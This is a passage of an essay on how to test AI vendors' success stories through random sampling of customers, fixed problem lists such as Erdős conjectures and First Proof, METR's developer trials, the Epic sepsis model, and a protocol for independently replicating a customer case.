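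A researcher also can't recruit whoever is willing and then lower the result to allow for optimism, because such a sample can understate the effect. Olsen cites a study by Bell and colleagues of a federal reading programme, whose average effect was significantly *smaller* in the kinds of districts that evaluators tend to recruit than in all the districts that received funding. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, points out that an experiment's own results can't reveal this kind of bias, since they may be right for the sites studied without showing how other sites would have differed. Readers can judge the risk only if the researcher publishes the sampling frame and the method of drawing from it.

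### What 96 deployments can show

If a share p of all customers succeed, the 95% margin of error from a random sample of n customers is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

The margin of error is widest when p is 50%, so a researcher who can't estimate p in advance should assume 50%. A margin of 10 percentage points then requires n to be 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.1², or about 96 customers. A margin of five points requires four times as many, about 384.

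The number of customers the vendor has makes little difference to the sample size needed, unless it is small. A sample of 96 works as well for a million customers as for 10,000, and if there are only 300, then 73 are enough. A researcher comparing banks with retailers would want a larger sample, with about 96 of each, and the difference between them would still have a margin of error of about 14 points.

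A sample of this size is also poor at detecting rare, serious harm. If the assistant caused none at the 96 companies, the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

#### Refusals

Refusals can add more uncertainty than sampling error. Suppose 70 of the 96 companies respond and 42 of those 70 succeeded, a success rate of 60%. The 26 that did not respond might all have failed or all have succeeded, so the rate for the whole sample lies between 44% (42 of 96) and 71% (68 of 96). Adding sampling error widens the range for all customers to roughly 34% to 80%.

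Replacing the companies that refused doesn't narrow this range. If the replacements refuse at the same rate, the researcher has to approach about 132 companies to get 96 responses, and the results at the other 36 or so remain unknown, the same share as before. Replacement keeps the sample large enough and preserves its mix of sizes and sectors, but companies whose projects went badly may be the least willing to discuss them, whatever their size.

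Money is usually better spent on persuading the original 96 to respond than on drawing a larger sample. If 90 of them responded and 60% of those had succeeded, the success rate for the whole sample would be between 56% and 62.5%. With a sample ten times larger but the original response rate, it could still be anywhere from 44% to 71%.

Because the vendor chose which 12 successes to publish, they show only that at least 12 of its 2,000 customers, or 0.6%, succeeded. If a researcher had drawn 12 customers at random and all of them had succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was at least 78%.

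### When there is money for only a few sites

A hospital group that wants to test an AI system may be able to afford pilots at only two or three of its 60 hospitals. A random sample that small could easily be unrepresentative.

Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, studied this problem using a programme that taught migrant workers and their families to send and receive money by mobile phone. An experiment on one migration route in Bangladesh had found that the programme increased the money workers sent home and reduced rural poverty. The researchers wanted to choose where to run a few more experiments to decide which of several hundred routes in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan should get the programme.

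They used the first experiment to build a model of how the effect might vary between routes. They then looked for the sites whose results would most improve decisions about all the others. The best sites tended to be fairly typical ones, because results from a typical site are more informative about other places.

Testing the programme only at the sites where it was expected to work best, then assuming that the results applied everywhere, could leave people substantially worse off than running no new experiment. Testing at a single random site was almost useless too. Adding more random sites helped, but the results were always much worse than with the best selection of sites.

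The comparison is somewhat unfair to random sampling, because the planner had to recommend the programme for every route or for none under the random method, but could decide separately for each route under the other method. That restriction may explain part of the gap. The results also depend on the model. Gechter and colleagues acknowledge that their design could perform worse if the model is wrong, so they mixed it with a simpler assumption that similar sites have similar effects.

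The hospital group should avoid running the pilot only at its most famous teaching hospital. It could list the features that seem likely to matter, such as size, software and staffing, and shortlist the hospitals closest to the middle on all of them. Drawing the pilot sites at random from that shortlist would stop anyone from picking a "typical" hospital because its director is enthusiastic. With a hundred sites, a random draw from the full list is simpler and doesn't require anyone to judge which hospitals are typical.

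### Fixed lists in mathematics

Mathematics already has several lists that people can use as frames, and they have produced both low and high success rates.

For FrontierMath Erdős, the benchmark that Adamczewski and Bloom designed for Epoch AI, Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 Erdős problems then open. He looked for the hardest and most interesting ones, and included a conjecture only if a human who settled it could expect to publish the result in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours to work. The models had no internet access and had to write a proof or disproof that a Lean checker would accept.

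A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, settled none.

The budget rule changed the score. OpenAI had not yet published GPT-6 Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom used those of an older model and later found that the attempts had cost nearly twice as much as they had thought. In one attempt, GPT-6 Astra disproved a conjecture from 1931 that Erdős called "perhaps my first serious problem". That attempt cost $405, which was over the budget, so they didn't count it. A vendor with no published budget would have had a strong incentive to feature the result.

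Adamczewski and Bloom also ran many further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, some with larger budgets or a different set-up:

| Conjecture | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Problem 74 | 6 of 6 |
| Problem 126 | 4 of 4 |
| Problem 1 | 2 of 4 |
| Problem 548 | 1 of 3 |
| Problem 571 | 1 of 3 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 |

The model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts at the first five problems and in none of the 172 at the others, so its chance of success varied widely between problems. A few more attempts at the same price would probably not settle most of these conjectures, though one attempt was enough for problems 74 and 126. The attempts cost more than $220,000 in total, or at least $44,000 per conjecture settled, compared with about $10,000 in the benchmark run.

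The 3% can't be extended to the other open Erdős problems, because Bloom did not draw these 68 conjectures at random and says the list reflects his own taste. Seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), so a single new idea might settle several at once. The score may also understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes writing the proof in Lean.

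#### The same list two months later

People or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 (25%) by October 29, according to the Adamczewski and Bloom benchmark's website. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI's October release of hundreds of manuscripts.

This figure is good evidence for OpenAI's showcase, because Bloom had picked the 68 conjectures before the release, and not to suit OpenAI's model. If OpenAI had solved only obscure problems that nobody had bothered with, its release would have had little effect on a list of the most interesting ones. But the figure isn't comparable to the 3%, because it includes solutions by anyone, by any method and at any cost.

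The resolved share of the whole Erdős collection has also risen, though it was higher to begin with. *Erdős problems in the AI era*, an online tracker, shows an increase from 35.5% to 47.2% since its first snapshot, but doesn't show which solutions involved AI.

#### The hundred most-discussed problems

A broader count gives an even higher figure. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems in mathematics by how often papers mention them. It found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four.

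This list makes it hard to believe that OpenAI and Anthropic were picking minor problems and making them sound important, as a reader who had seen only their announcements might reasonably have suspected. It also counts against the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

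The 32% is a share of problems, though, not of attempts. AI companies have good reason to try famous problems repeatedly, and may have failed many times on each one before succeeding. The figure therefore shows how much of the list AI solved with a very large effort, but a mathematician can't use it to predict what one attempt at a new problem would achieve.

#### OpenAI's own list

OpenAI's October release came from a list the company compiled itself. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI tried about 4,000 problems and presented results on 372. It described 63% of the 372 as fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems it tried.

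In an earlier announcement, OpenAI reported a success rate of 45%. Its models are unlikely to have become at least five times worse, so the two sets of problems were probably very different. A company that chooses its own problems can get almost any success rate it likes, even if it counts every failure.

Leech and colleagues also note that the October results included apparent proofs for 90 of the 500 open problems that language models ranked as most important. ProofAtlas produced this ranking, *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), by having several models compare problems in pairs. The rate on that list is 18%, well above the 9% on OpenAI's own list, so the release evidently did not consist mainly of trivial problems. ProofAtlas warns that its ranking is not an expert consensus, and the models may overrate the kinds of problem they handle well.

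The ProofAtlas list also shows why a researcher has to decide in advance what counts as a success. In the October 6 edition, 243 of the 500 problems are open but have some special cases solved, and counting those as successes would greatly change the result.

### A sample of Danish workers

The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard used a very different sampling frame for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). They surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots seemed likely to matter, such as software development, teaching and journalism. They linked the workers' answers to official records of pay and working hours.

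Most employers were encouraging workers to use chatbots, but the average time saving was only about 3%. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on pay or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%.

Unlike a customer list, official records are not controlled by an AI vendor, and they contain information about people who don't answer the survey, so researchers can check whether respondents are unusual.

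These results and the most impressive customer stories can both be true. If a chatbot halves the time someone spends on tasks that fill 6% of their week, it saves them 3% of the week, but a showcase would report the 50%. Pay is an imperfect measure of what AI achieves, because an employer may keep the gains. The time savings are also imperfect measures, because workers estimated their own. The surveys are a good example of how to sample, but a poor guide to what workers gain in late 2026, because they date from 2023 and 2024, when chatbots were far weaker and few people had AI agents that could do a task from start to finish.

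### Why the answers differ

The results from these lists range from almost nothing to about a third:

| Frame | What counts as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom's 68 conjectures, benchmark run | A model settles it in one attempt for $300 | 3% for the best of five models |
| Bloom's 68 conjectures, by October 29 | Anyone settles it, at any cost | 25% |
| OpenAI's list of about 4,000 problems | OpenAI's model solves all or part of it | About 9% |
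| 100 most-discussed open problems | Anyone settles it within six months | 32% |
| Danish workers in 11 occupations | No pass mark; average time saved | About 3% |

Money and effort explain much of the difference between the two results for Bloom's list. The result under a $300 limit shows what an ordinary mathematician might get from a model in one attempt, while the later count reflects everything that companies and mathematicians tried over two months. OpenAI's October release also came from a model that outsiders could not use.

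The Danish figure averages time savings over everything people do at work, including the many hours in which a chatbot is no help, whereas a solved problem shows only that AI succeeded at least once. Even if AI solved all 100 of the most-discussed problems, a teacher might still save only an hour or two a week.

A fixed list isn't biased toward making AI look worse than the vendor's announcements do. The list of 100 problems has shown that the results companies promoted in spring 2026 were part of something much larger, though at the time they could have passed for a few lucky successes. In the Danish survey, by contrast, most workers' gains were much smaller than those in typical customer stories.

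### Selection in independent studies

A researcher with no commercial interest in the result can still draw an unrepresentative sample. Two trials by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, show how this can happen.

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on each one. Because they listed the tasks beforehand, they couldn't make AI look more productive by splitting a job into several smaller ones.

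The developers expected AI to cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had saved 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Becker and colleagues found the developers through their own professional networks and by contacting active contributors to large, popular projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards. A developer who already knows a project well has less to gain from an assistant than a newcomer does, and only 44% of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Many people have applied the result to AI coding tools in general, but Becker and colleagues wrote that it did not show AI to be useless in other settings.

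#### Developers who would not work without AI

METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and reported the results in February (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
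| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR considers the new figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which one compared to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

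Holding tasks back from a trial can greatly change its result. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour. AI would halve the time for 40 of them and make no difference to the other 60, so the true saving is 20%. If the developer holds back 30 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with, the measured saving on the remaining 70 is only about 7%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds. That is plausible but assumes that developers avoided tasks on which AI really would have saved more time. Developers in the first trial were badly wrong about the average effect of AI, though they may still be right about which tasks it helps with most.

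Other problems had less predictable effects. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably changed who took part. Some developers did other work while an AI agent was running and could not say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks that the coin toss had assigned to be done without AI.

Each of the obvious remedies has drawbacks. METR could set the tasks itself, but would then learn less about developers' real work. It could assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI, so that nobody could hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimates would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules. A researcher could also compare a new AI tool with an older one. Most developers would probably accept that, and the comparison may be more useful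 to a company whose staff already use AI.

METR disclosed these problems and advised readers not to put much weight on its figures. A vendor's customer story can have the same selection bias without anyone noticing, because enthusiastic customers are also the most likely to volunteer.

### Getting access to the customer list

A researcher can sample 96 of a vendor's 2,000 customers without learning the names of the rest, which vendors have good reasons to keep private. The vendor could supply a numbered list showing only each customer's size, sector and start date. The researcher would pick numbers at random and learn the names of only the customers drawn, under a confidentiality agreement.

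The vendor should have to submit its customer list before the draw, so that it can't remove a customer once it knows who is in the sample. The vendor could also send engineers to help the chosen customers, but this won't affect the results if the researcher measures them over a period that ended before the draw.

A vendor might leave its worst customers off the list. To check, the researcher could search job advertisements, conference talks and public contracts for companies that use the product. If the researcher finds 40 such companies and only 30 are on the list, about a quarter of the customers that outsiders can identify are missing. The vendor may have a good explanation, such as that the missing customers bought the product through a reseller, and the researcher should report it.

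Some buyers don't need to ask the vendor for a list of deployments. A government that has bought an assistant for hundreds of offices, or a large company that has bought one for many branches, already has the list and can require those sites to take part. The results would apply only to similar offices or branches, but would include places where nobody wanted the system. If only the vendor has the list, a major customer could make an independent researcher's access to it a condition of the contract.

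Vendors whose products usually work can benefit from agreeing to random sampling, because it is one of the few ways they can prove that their products usually work.

### Results that date quickly

A study of this kind might take a year, with three months for recruitment, six for the outcome period and three for analysis. By the time it is published, the vendor will probably have replaced the model. METR's first trial covered tools from February to June 2025, and by early 2026 METR already believed that developers were benefiting more from AI.

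One solution is to sample continuously, drawing 24 new customers every quarter instead of 96 once a year. A single quarter's result would have a margin of error of about 20 points, so only a large change would be detectable, but pooling the latest four quarters would bring the margin back to ten. The researcher would need to record which model each customer was using, since a vendor can change the model in a product without renaming the product.

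Customers also change over time. If enthusiasts buy first, next year's customers will probably have less skill and less interest in AI than this year's. Bouyamourn proposes that researchers state the direction in which future users are likely to differ, then choose the sites that minimize the worst-case error. In simulations based on school and microcredit experiments, this produced less bias than methods that ignored the change, but the simulations assumed that the researcher had guessed the direction correctly. For AI, this method would mean including more customers with little technical skill than the current customer list would suggest.

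Fixed task lists are much faster and cheaper to reuse. The GPT-6 Astra run on Bloom's 68 conjectures cost about $20,000, and each attempt was limited to 72 hours of working time. But published solutions can end up in the training data of later models, which might then repeat a proof instead of finding one. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out any conjecture solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all the models on the rest. This also changes older scores. Without the 17 conjectures solved by the end of October, GPT-6 Astra's benchmark score falls from two out of 68 to zero out of 51.

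## How a third party could replicate a showcase

Random sampling shows how a vendor's customers usually fare, but it needs the customer list and can take a year. Someone who doubts a particular story can try to repeat its result instead. In an independent replication, someone other than the vendor controls the run and the grading. The conclusions it can support depend on how much of the original case the replicator changes.

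### Four grades of replication

| Grade | What changes | Premise it tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the same case from its logs | Only who runs it | The result happened as described |
| 2. Repeat the task with a new user | The user | The AI system, and not the user or the vendor's staff, was responsible |
| 3. Repeat it at a new site | The site, and usually the users | The site and the user resemble the target population |
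| 4. Try fresh tasks of the same kind | The task | Nobody picked the case for its outcome |

Even the lowest grade can mean several things. In their survey of AI in mathematics, Jiang and colleagues distinguish rebuilding a finished product, rerunning the process that made it, and working out the argument again independently. The programmers who got Cursor's browser working from its published code rebuilt the product, but they did not learn whether the agents could write it a second time.

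AI output varies, so one failed rerun proves little. If a system succeeds at a task half the time, five reruns will all fail only about 3% of the time. Vendors also retire old models, and then nobody can rerun the case, but a third party could still check the logs to see what people typed and how many times they tried.

For the second grade, the new user should lack whatever advantage the first one had. When Alex Lupsasca tested GPT-5 on the symmetries of a black hole equation, he already knew the answer. In a fair repeat, the user would be a physicist who knows the field but not that result.

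A single new site is a weak test if the vendor suggests it, because the vendor may pick its second-most successful deployment. The replicator should choose the site instead, preferably at random from a list of fairly typical sites.

Testing the system on fresh tasks does the most to remove selection bias, because nobody knows in advance how it will do on them. FrontierMath Erdős uses open problems for this purpose, and *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tests models on randomly sampled conjectures. But fresh tasks can't refute the original result, so anyone who disputes that the system achieved it at least once has to go back to the original case.

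### First Proof's first batch

First Proof, a project run by university mathematicians, tested AI systems on new problems three times in 2026. In February, *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) set out ten questions from the mathematicians' own research. The mathematicians had already answered each question with a proof of roughly five pages or less, but they kept the proofs off the internet until about a week after publishing the questions.

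In the meantime, anyone could try the questions with any system. The organisers asked for complete transcripts, but they did not check how much people had helped and set no formal grading scheme. They said the exercise was not yet a benchmark.

OpenAI tried all ten questions with an internal model. Its *Our First Proof submissions* (February 20, 2026) says that at least five of the answers had a high chance of being correct and that several others were still under review. The company had also thought its answer to problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other people's analysis.

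It is hard to say which system solved those five problems. The model was still in training, and James Lee, an OpenAI researcher, said it solved two at first and at least three more later. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts, and for some problems they picked the best of a few answers. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was "not as clean as we would like in a properly controlled evaluation".

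The tasks were new, but the vendor still controlled the runs and chose which attempts to present. The mistake over problem 2 is a good argument for outside grading, because OpenAI employs strong mathematicians and had strong reason to avoid a public error, yet still believed a wrong proof.

### The second batch, and a 70% that nobody scored

The organisers ran everything themselves for the second batch. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes how they gave four systems ten new unpublished problems, 24 hours and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were harnesses built by university teams. A harness is a program that calls existing models many times and checks their work.

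Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions. The organisers replaced each system's name with a random animal name and gave every solution to two or three referees. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The organisers told referees to call a borderline error minor only if they would trust a specialist to fix it without anyone checking the correction.

| System | Team | Passes out of 10 | Cost |
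|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Reporting this as AI solving 70% of research problems would be misleading, because no single system solved that many. A mathematician would get seven by running all four systems, for about $9,100, and then having experts pick out a good answer to each problem wherever there was one.

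Without the experts, the mathematician would have 39 solutions, of which 17 (44%) passed. The failed ones could be convincing. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem that would have settled the question at once to a real paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. On problem 5, the same model claimed a complete proof, but it contained an error that Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would find hard to isolate.

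There were 39 solutions rather than 40 because errors in OpenAI's service stopped ProofCouncil from producing anything on problem 6. OpenAI's own entry answered that problem on a separate retry. The organisers thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have passed too, which would have raised its score by ten percentage points, since there were only ten problems. They later described its October score of nine as two more than in June, which implies it scored seven in June.

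### The third batch

First Proof (2026) announced the third set of results on October 14. The organisers again ran the systems for up to 24 hours without human input, this time on problems with human proofs of up to 12 pages. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about 30 referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A wrong answer could score below zero, so a system could do better by leaving a problem blank.

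*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an average of at least 0.5 counted as correct.

| System | Main model | Correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
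| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege (Anthropic) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. The counting method that gave 70% in June would now give 100%, although individual systems scored from zero to nine. This combined figure can rise as more systems enter, even if none of them improves.

Siege left five of the ten problems blank and got three of the other five right. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. Leaving problems blank does not seem to have made Siege's other answers more reliable, though five answers are too few to be sure. Humanize was the first entrant built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It cost about $2,000, and every solution it submitted contained major errors.

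GPT-6 Astra cost $36 for all ten problems and ProofCouncil cost $1,888. ProofCouncil solved two more problems, at an extra cost of about $926 each. Its higher score is weak evidence that the harness is better at all. ProofCouncil solved three problems that GPT-6 Astra missed and missed one that GPT-6 Astra solved. If the two were equally good, those four problems would split at least that unevenly 62.5% of the time.

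### How First Proof's rules affect the scores

First Proof tests only models that the public can use. In June, that rule excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Claude Mythos, as Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician, told Castelvecchi that he would have liked to see the companies' internal models tested. The scores therefore understate what AI can do at its best, but public models are the right ones to test for a mathematician deciding what to pay for.

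Participation was voluntary, which probably had the opposite effect, because a company that expects a poor score can stay out. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that only OpenAI and the three university teams agreed to the June rules, and that Anthropic had donated money but not entered a model.

The organisers also tried the candidate problems for the second batch on several models before choosing the final ten. None of these models solved any of the ten within 30 minutes. The organisers dropped two other problems because a model had found that the answer followed quickly from published work. Questions like that come up in research, and a tool that spots them is useful, so leaving them out lowers the scores. If both had stayed in and ProofCouncil had solved them, its June result would have been eight out of 12 (67%) instead of six out of ten (60%).

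A different rule makes the test easier by limiting it to results that already had a proof, of at most eight pages in June and 12 in October. Every problem therefore has a fairly short solution, which may not be true of open problems. That is probably a large part of why GPT-6 Astra scored 70% here and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős, where it also had to write its proofs in Lean.

Using only ten problems makes the scores imprecise but doesn't bias them in either direction. The October problems were not a random sample of some larger set, since the organisers balanced the second batch by field, geography and perceived difficulty. Even if they had been, seven correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate from about 35% to 93%.

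The first batch had no outside funding, but the later two accepted unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic. Any effect would probably favour the companies, since organisers hoping for another donation might choose gentler rules or kinder wording. There is little sign of this in the scores, and Anthropic's entry came fourth out of five.

There were also some useful safeguards in June. None of the donated money went to the editorial board, and problem contributors agreed not to work for AI companies during the project. Referees received some of the money as research funding, but they did not know whose solutions they were grading. The organisers published the solutions, referee reports and logs, so anyone who suspects leniency can regrade the answers.

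### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals and companies often need the third grade, a repeat at a new site. One of the best-known examples involves an older, simpler kind of AI, a model that uses a patient's records to estimate the risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic medical records, developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and sold it. Hundreds of hospitals came to use it.

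Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 is perfect.

Wong and colleagues (2021), in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, about a third. Roughly seven in eight alerts were false alarms. The model did identify 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all cases, who had not received antibiotics in time.

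Epic objected that the researchers had taken a hypothetical approach and had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. The objection has some merit, because a hospital can choose a higher threshold to get fewer false alarms or a lower one to miss fewer cases. But the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised the AUC from 0.63 to 0.76. Retraining the model on Michigan's patients might have done so, but Epic's published range would then have been weak evidence of how the model performs as delivered. Epic and the Michigan team also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap.

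Later evidence is mixed. Lyons and colleagues (2023), also in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, found that the model's accuracy varied among nine hospitals in a single network. In *NEJM AI*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined when the model gave its warnings. The AUC was 0.62 when they used only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and the model did no better than chance when they used only scores from before doctors had recognised the illness. It may have been picking up signs in the records that doctors were already worried.

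Tarabichi and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Care Medicine*, reported a more encouraging result from a randomised trial at a Cleveland emergency department, where showing the model's alerts to doctors and pharmacists cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. A mediocre predictor can evidently help if the right people see its alerts and act on them. The health news site STAT reported that Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

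### Do outsiders get less out of a system?

Almost any AI vendor could respond to an unflattering test as Epic did, by arguing that outsiders don't know how to set up the system, so their results understate what it can do.

A third party's setup does sometimes lower a model's score. The Princeton team behind Momus reported that timeouts or a similar fault had corrupted at least four of its calls in June, and it passed only one problem. In October, MerLean scored four using a harness with GPT-6 Astra, while the model scored seven with only a prompt. But ProofCouncil, built by outsiders on OpenAI's models, did at least as well as OpenAI's own entry in both June and October. Its developers had asked other mathematicians for practice problems and received 30 within days, so outsiders who prepare properly may not be at a disadvantage.

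The objection justifies letting the vendor set up the system, but not letting it choose the tasks, supervise the run or grade the answers. First Proof separates these jobs. OpenAI supplied the prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the organisers ran the model at its highest reasoning setting on problems OpenAI had not seen. Anthropic supplied Siege in October on similar terms. A company that has supplied its own setup can hardly blame a low score on someone else's poor prompting.

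A replicator with enough money could run each task twice, once with the vendor's set-up and once with the default one an ordinary customer gets. A large gap between the scores would mean that much of the showcase's success depended on expert help. The default score would then be the better guide for customers without that help.

Some ways to cheat remain. The tests run on the vendor's servers, so the vendor could in principle read the tasks as they arrive and have people work on them. A time limit makes this harder. The vendor could also keep the tasks, so nobody should reuse them. First Proof did not pretest problems on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro because it had no option that stopped OpenAI from keeping the data. A vendor could also submit a set-up too expensive for any customer, which a spending limit would prevent.

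### A protocol for one customer story

Anthropic's story about the payments firm Satispay modernising a core service with Claude would be reasonable to replicate, because its tenfold speed-up depends on an estimate that the work would otherwise have taken four weeks.

A researcher could proceed like this:

1. Ask Satispay and Anthropic for the code before and after the project, the prompts, the model version and everyone's hours, then check that the new service works and rerun the job several times from the old code.
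2. Find 24 similar jobs, some at Satispay and the rest at three or four other firms that Anthropic did not suggest. Each firm lists its jobs before anyone knows which will use AI.
3. Publish the plan, including the outcome measure and the result that would count as a success.
4. Let Anthropic supply the set-up and try it on a few practice jobs, then freeze it.
5. Toss a coin to decide which 12 jobs engineers do with Claude and which 12 without, under the same rules for testing and review.
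6. Have graders who don't know which jobs used AI judge the finished code.
7. Publish everything on a date fixed in advance.

Step 1 is the first of the four grades of replication, and the 24 jobs cover the other three. If Anthropic had published a full disclosure list with the story, the researcher would already have much of what step 1 requires.

#### The plan

Preregistration means publishing the plan before the results exist. The main outcome could be the total hours people spend on a job until the code passes its tests, including time checking and correcting Claude's work. The third party might specify in the plan that a speed-up of at least fivefold supports the story, one between twofold and fivefold supports a weaker version, and one below twofold does not support it.

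The plan also needs rules for accidents. After what happened to ProofCouncil, one obvious rule is to give every system the same number of retries if the vendor's service fails. The plan should also cover unfinished jobs, because dropping them would make whichever group abandoned more of them look better than it was.

Twenty-four jobs are enough to test a claim this large. Suppose about two-thirds of jobs take between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median time. If the jobs with Claude were three times faster, the 95% confidence interval for the speed-up would run from about 1.5 to six times. That would rule out both no effect and the typical tenfold speed-up that a reader might expect from the headline, but a wide range in between would remain possible.

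#### The logs

The logs should record every prompt, every restart, the model version, the cost, and the hours worked by the customer's staff and the vendor's. Software can capture most of this automatically. Hours are harder to record because engineers may do other work while an agent runs, a problem that spoiled some of METR's measurements. Asking people to note when they start and stop paying attention to a job is tedious but probably good enough.

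The researcher should keep the logs even if the firms won't allow full publication. Someone else could then inspect them under a confidentiality agreement.

#### Blind grading

The people or systems that did the work should not grade it. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had AI agents check their own proof steps, and the agents rejected three of 831. A fresh AI checker rejected 20 of 206 steps that the agents had accepted. The difference between 0.4% and nearly 10% is large, although the 206 steps were not a random sample.

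For software, the researcher can grade the work mostly with tests written beforehand and kept from both groups of engineers. The researcher would then remove names, comments and the change history, and experienced programmers would judge whether the code is clear enough to maintain. They may still recognise Claude's style, so the researcher can ask them to guess which jobs used AI. If they guess right much more than half the time, readers should put more weight on the tests. Counting faults over the next three months would catch problems that graders miss.

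#### The budget

Doing the work without AI is the expensive part, which may be why Satispay used an estimate. Twelve jobs of four weeks each would take 48 engineer-weeks, or $192,000 at $4,000 per week. The firms need these jobs done anyway, so they might pay part of the cost. Using smaller jobs, estimated at a week each, would reduce the cost to $48,000, but Claude might be better or worse at small jobs than at the kind in the story.

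Engineers may also refuse to work without AI, as many of METR's developers did. Giving the control group an older model would avoid this problem, but the study could not then test the original claim directly.

The plan should limit spending on the AI system to what an ordinary customer would pay for such a job. If the vendor helps fund the study, it should pay its full share before the work starts so that it can't withhold money over a disappointing result.

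#### A duty to publish

Before the first job starts, everyone should sign an agreement that the researcher will publish the results whatever they are. First Proof required its June entrants to let it release all output, logs and code on June 10, a date it had set before running any tests. The vendor could have 30 days to point out factual errors or confidential details, and the researcher could print the vendor's reply next to the results. The vendor should not be able to veto publication. If the vendor or a firm pulls out, the researcher should report that along with any results so far.

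The duty matters just as much for the researcher, who may get attention more easily by debunking a famous story than by confirming it. A public register that lists each replication before it starts would let readers count the ones that nobody published.
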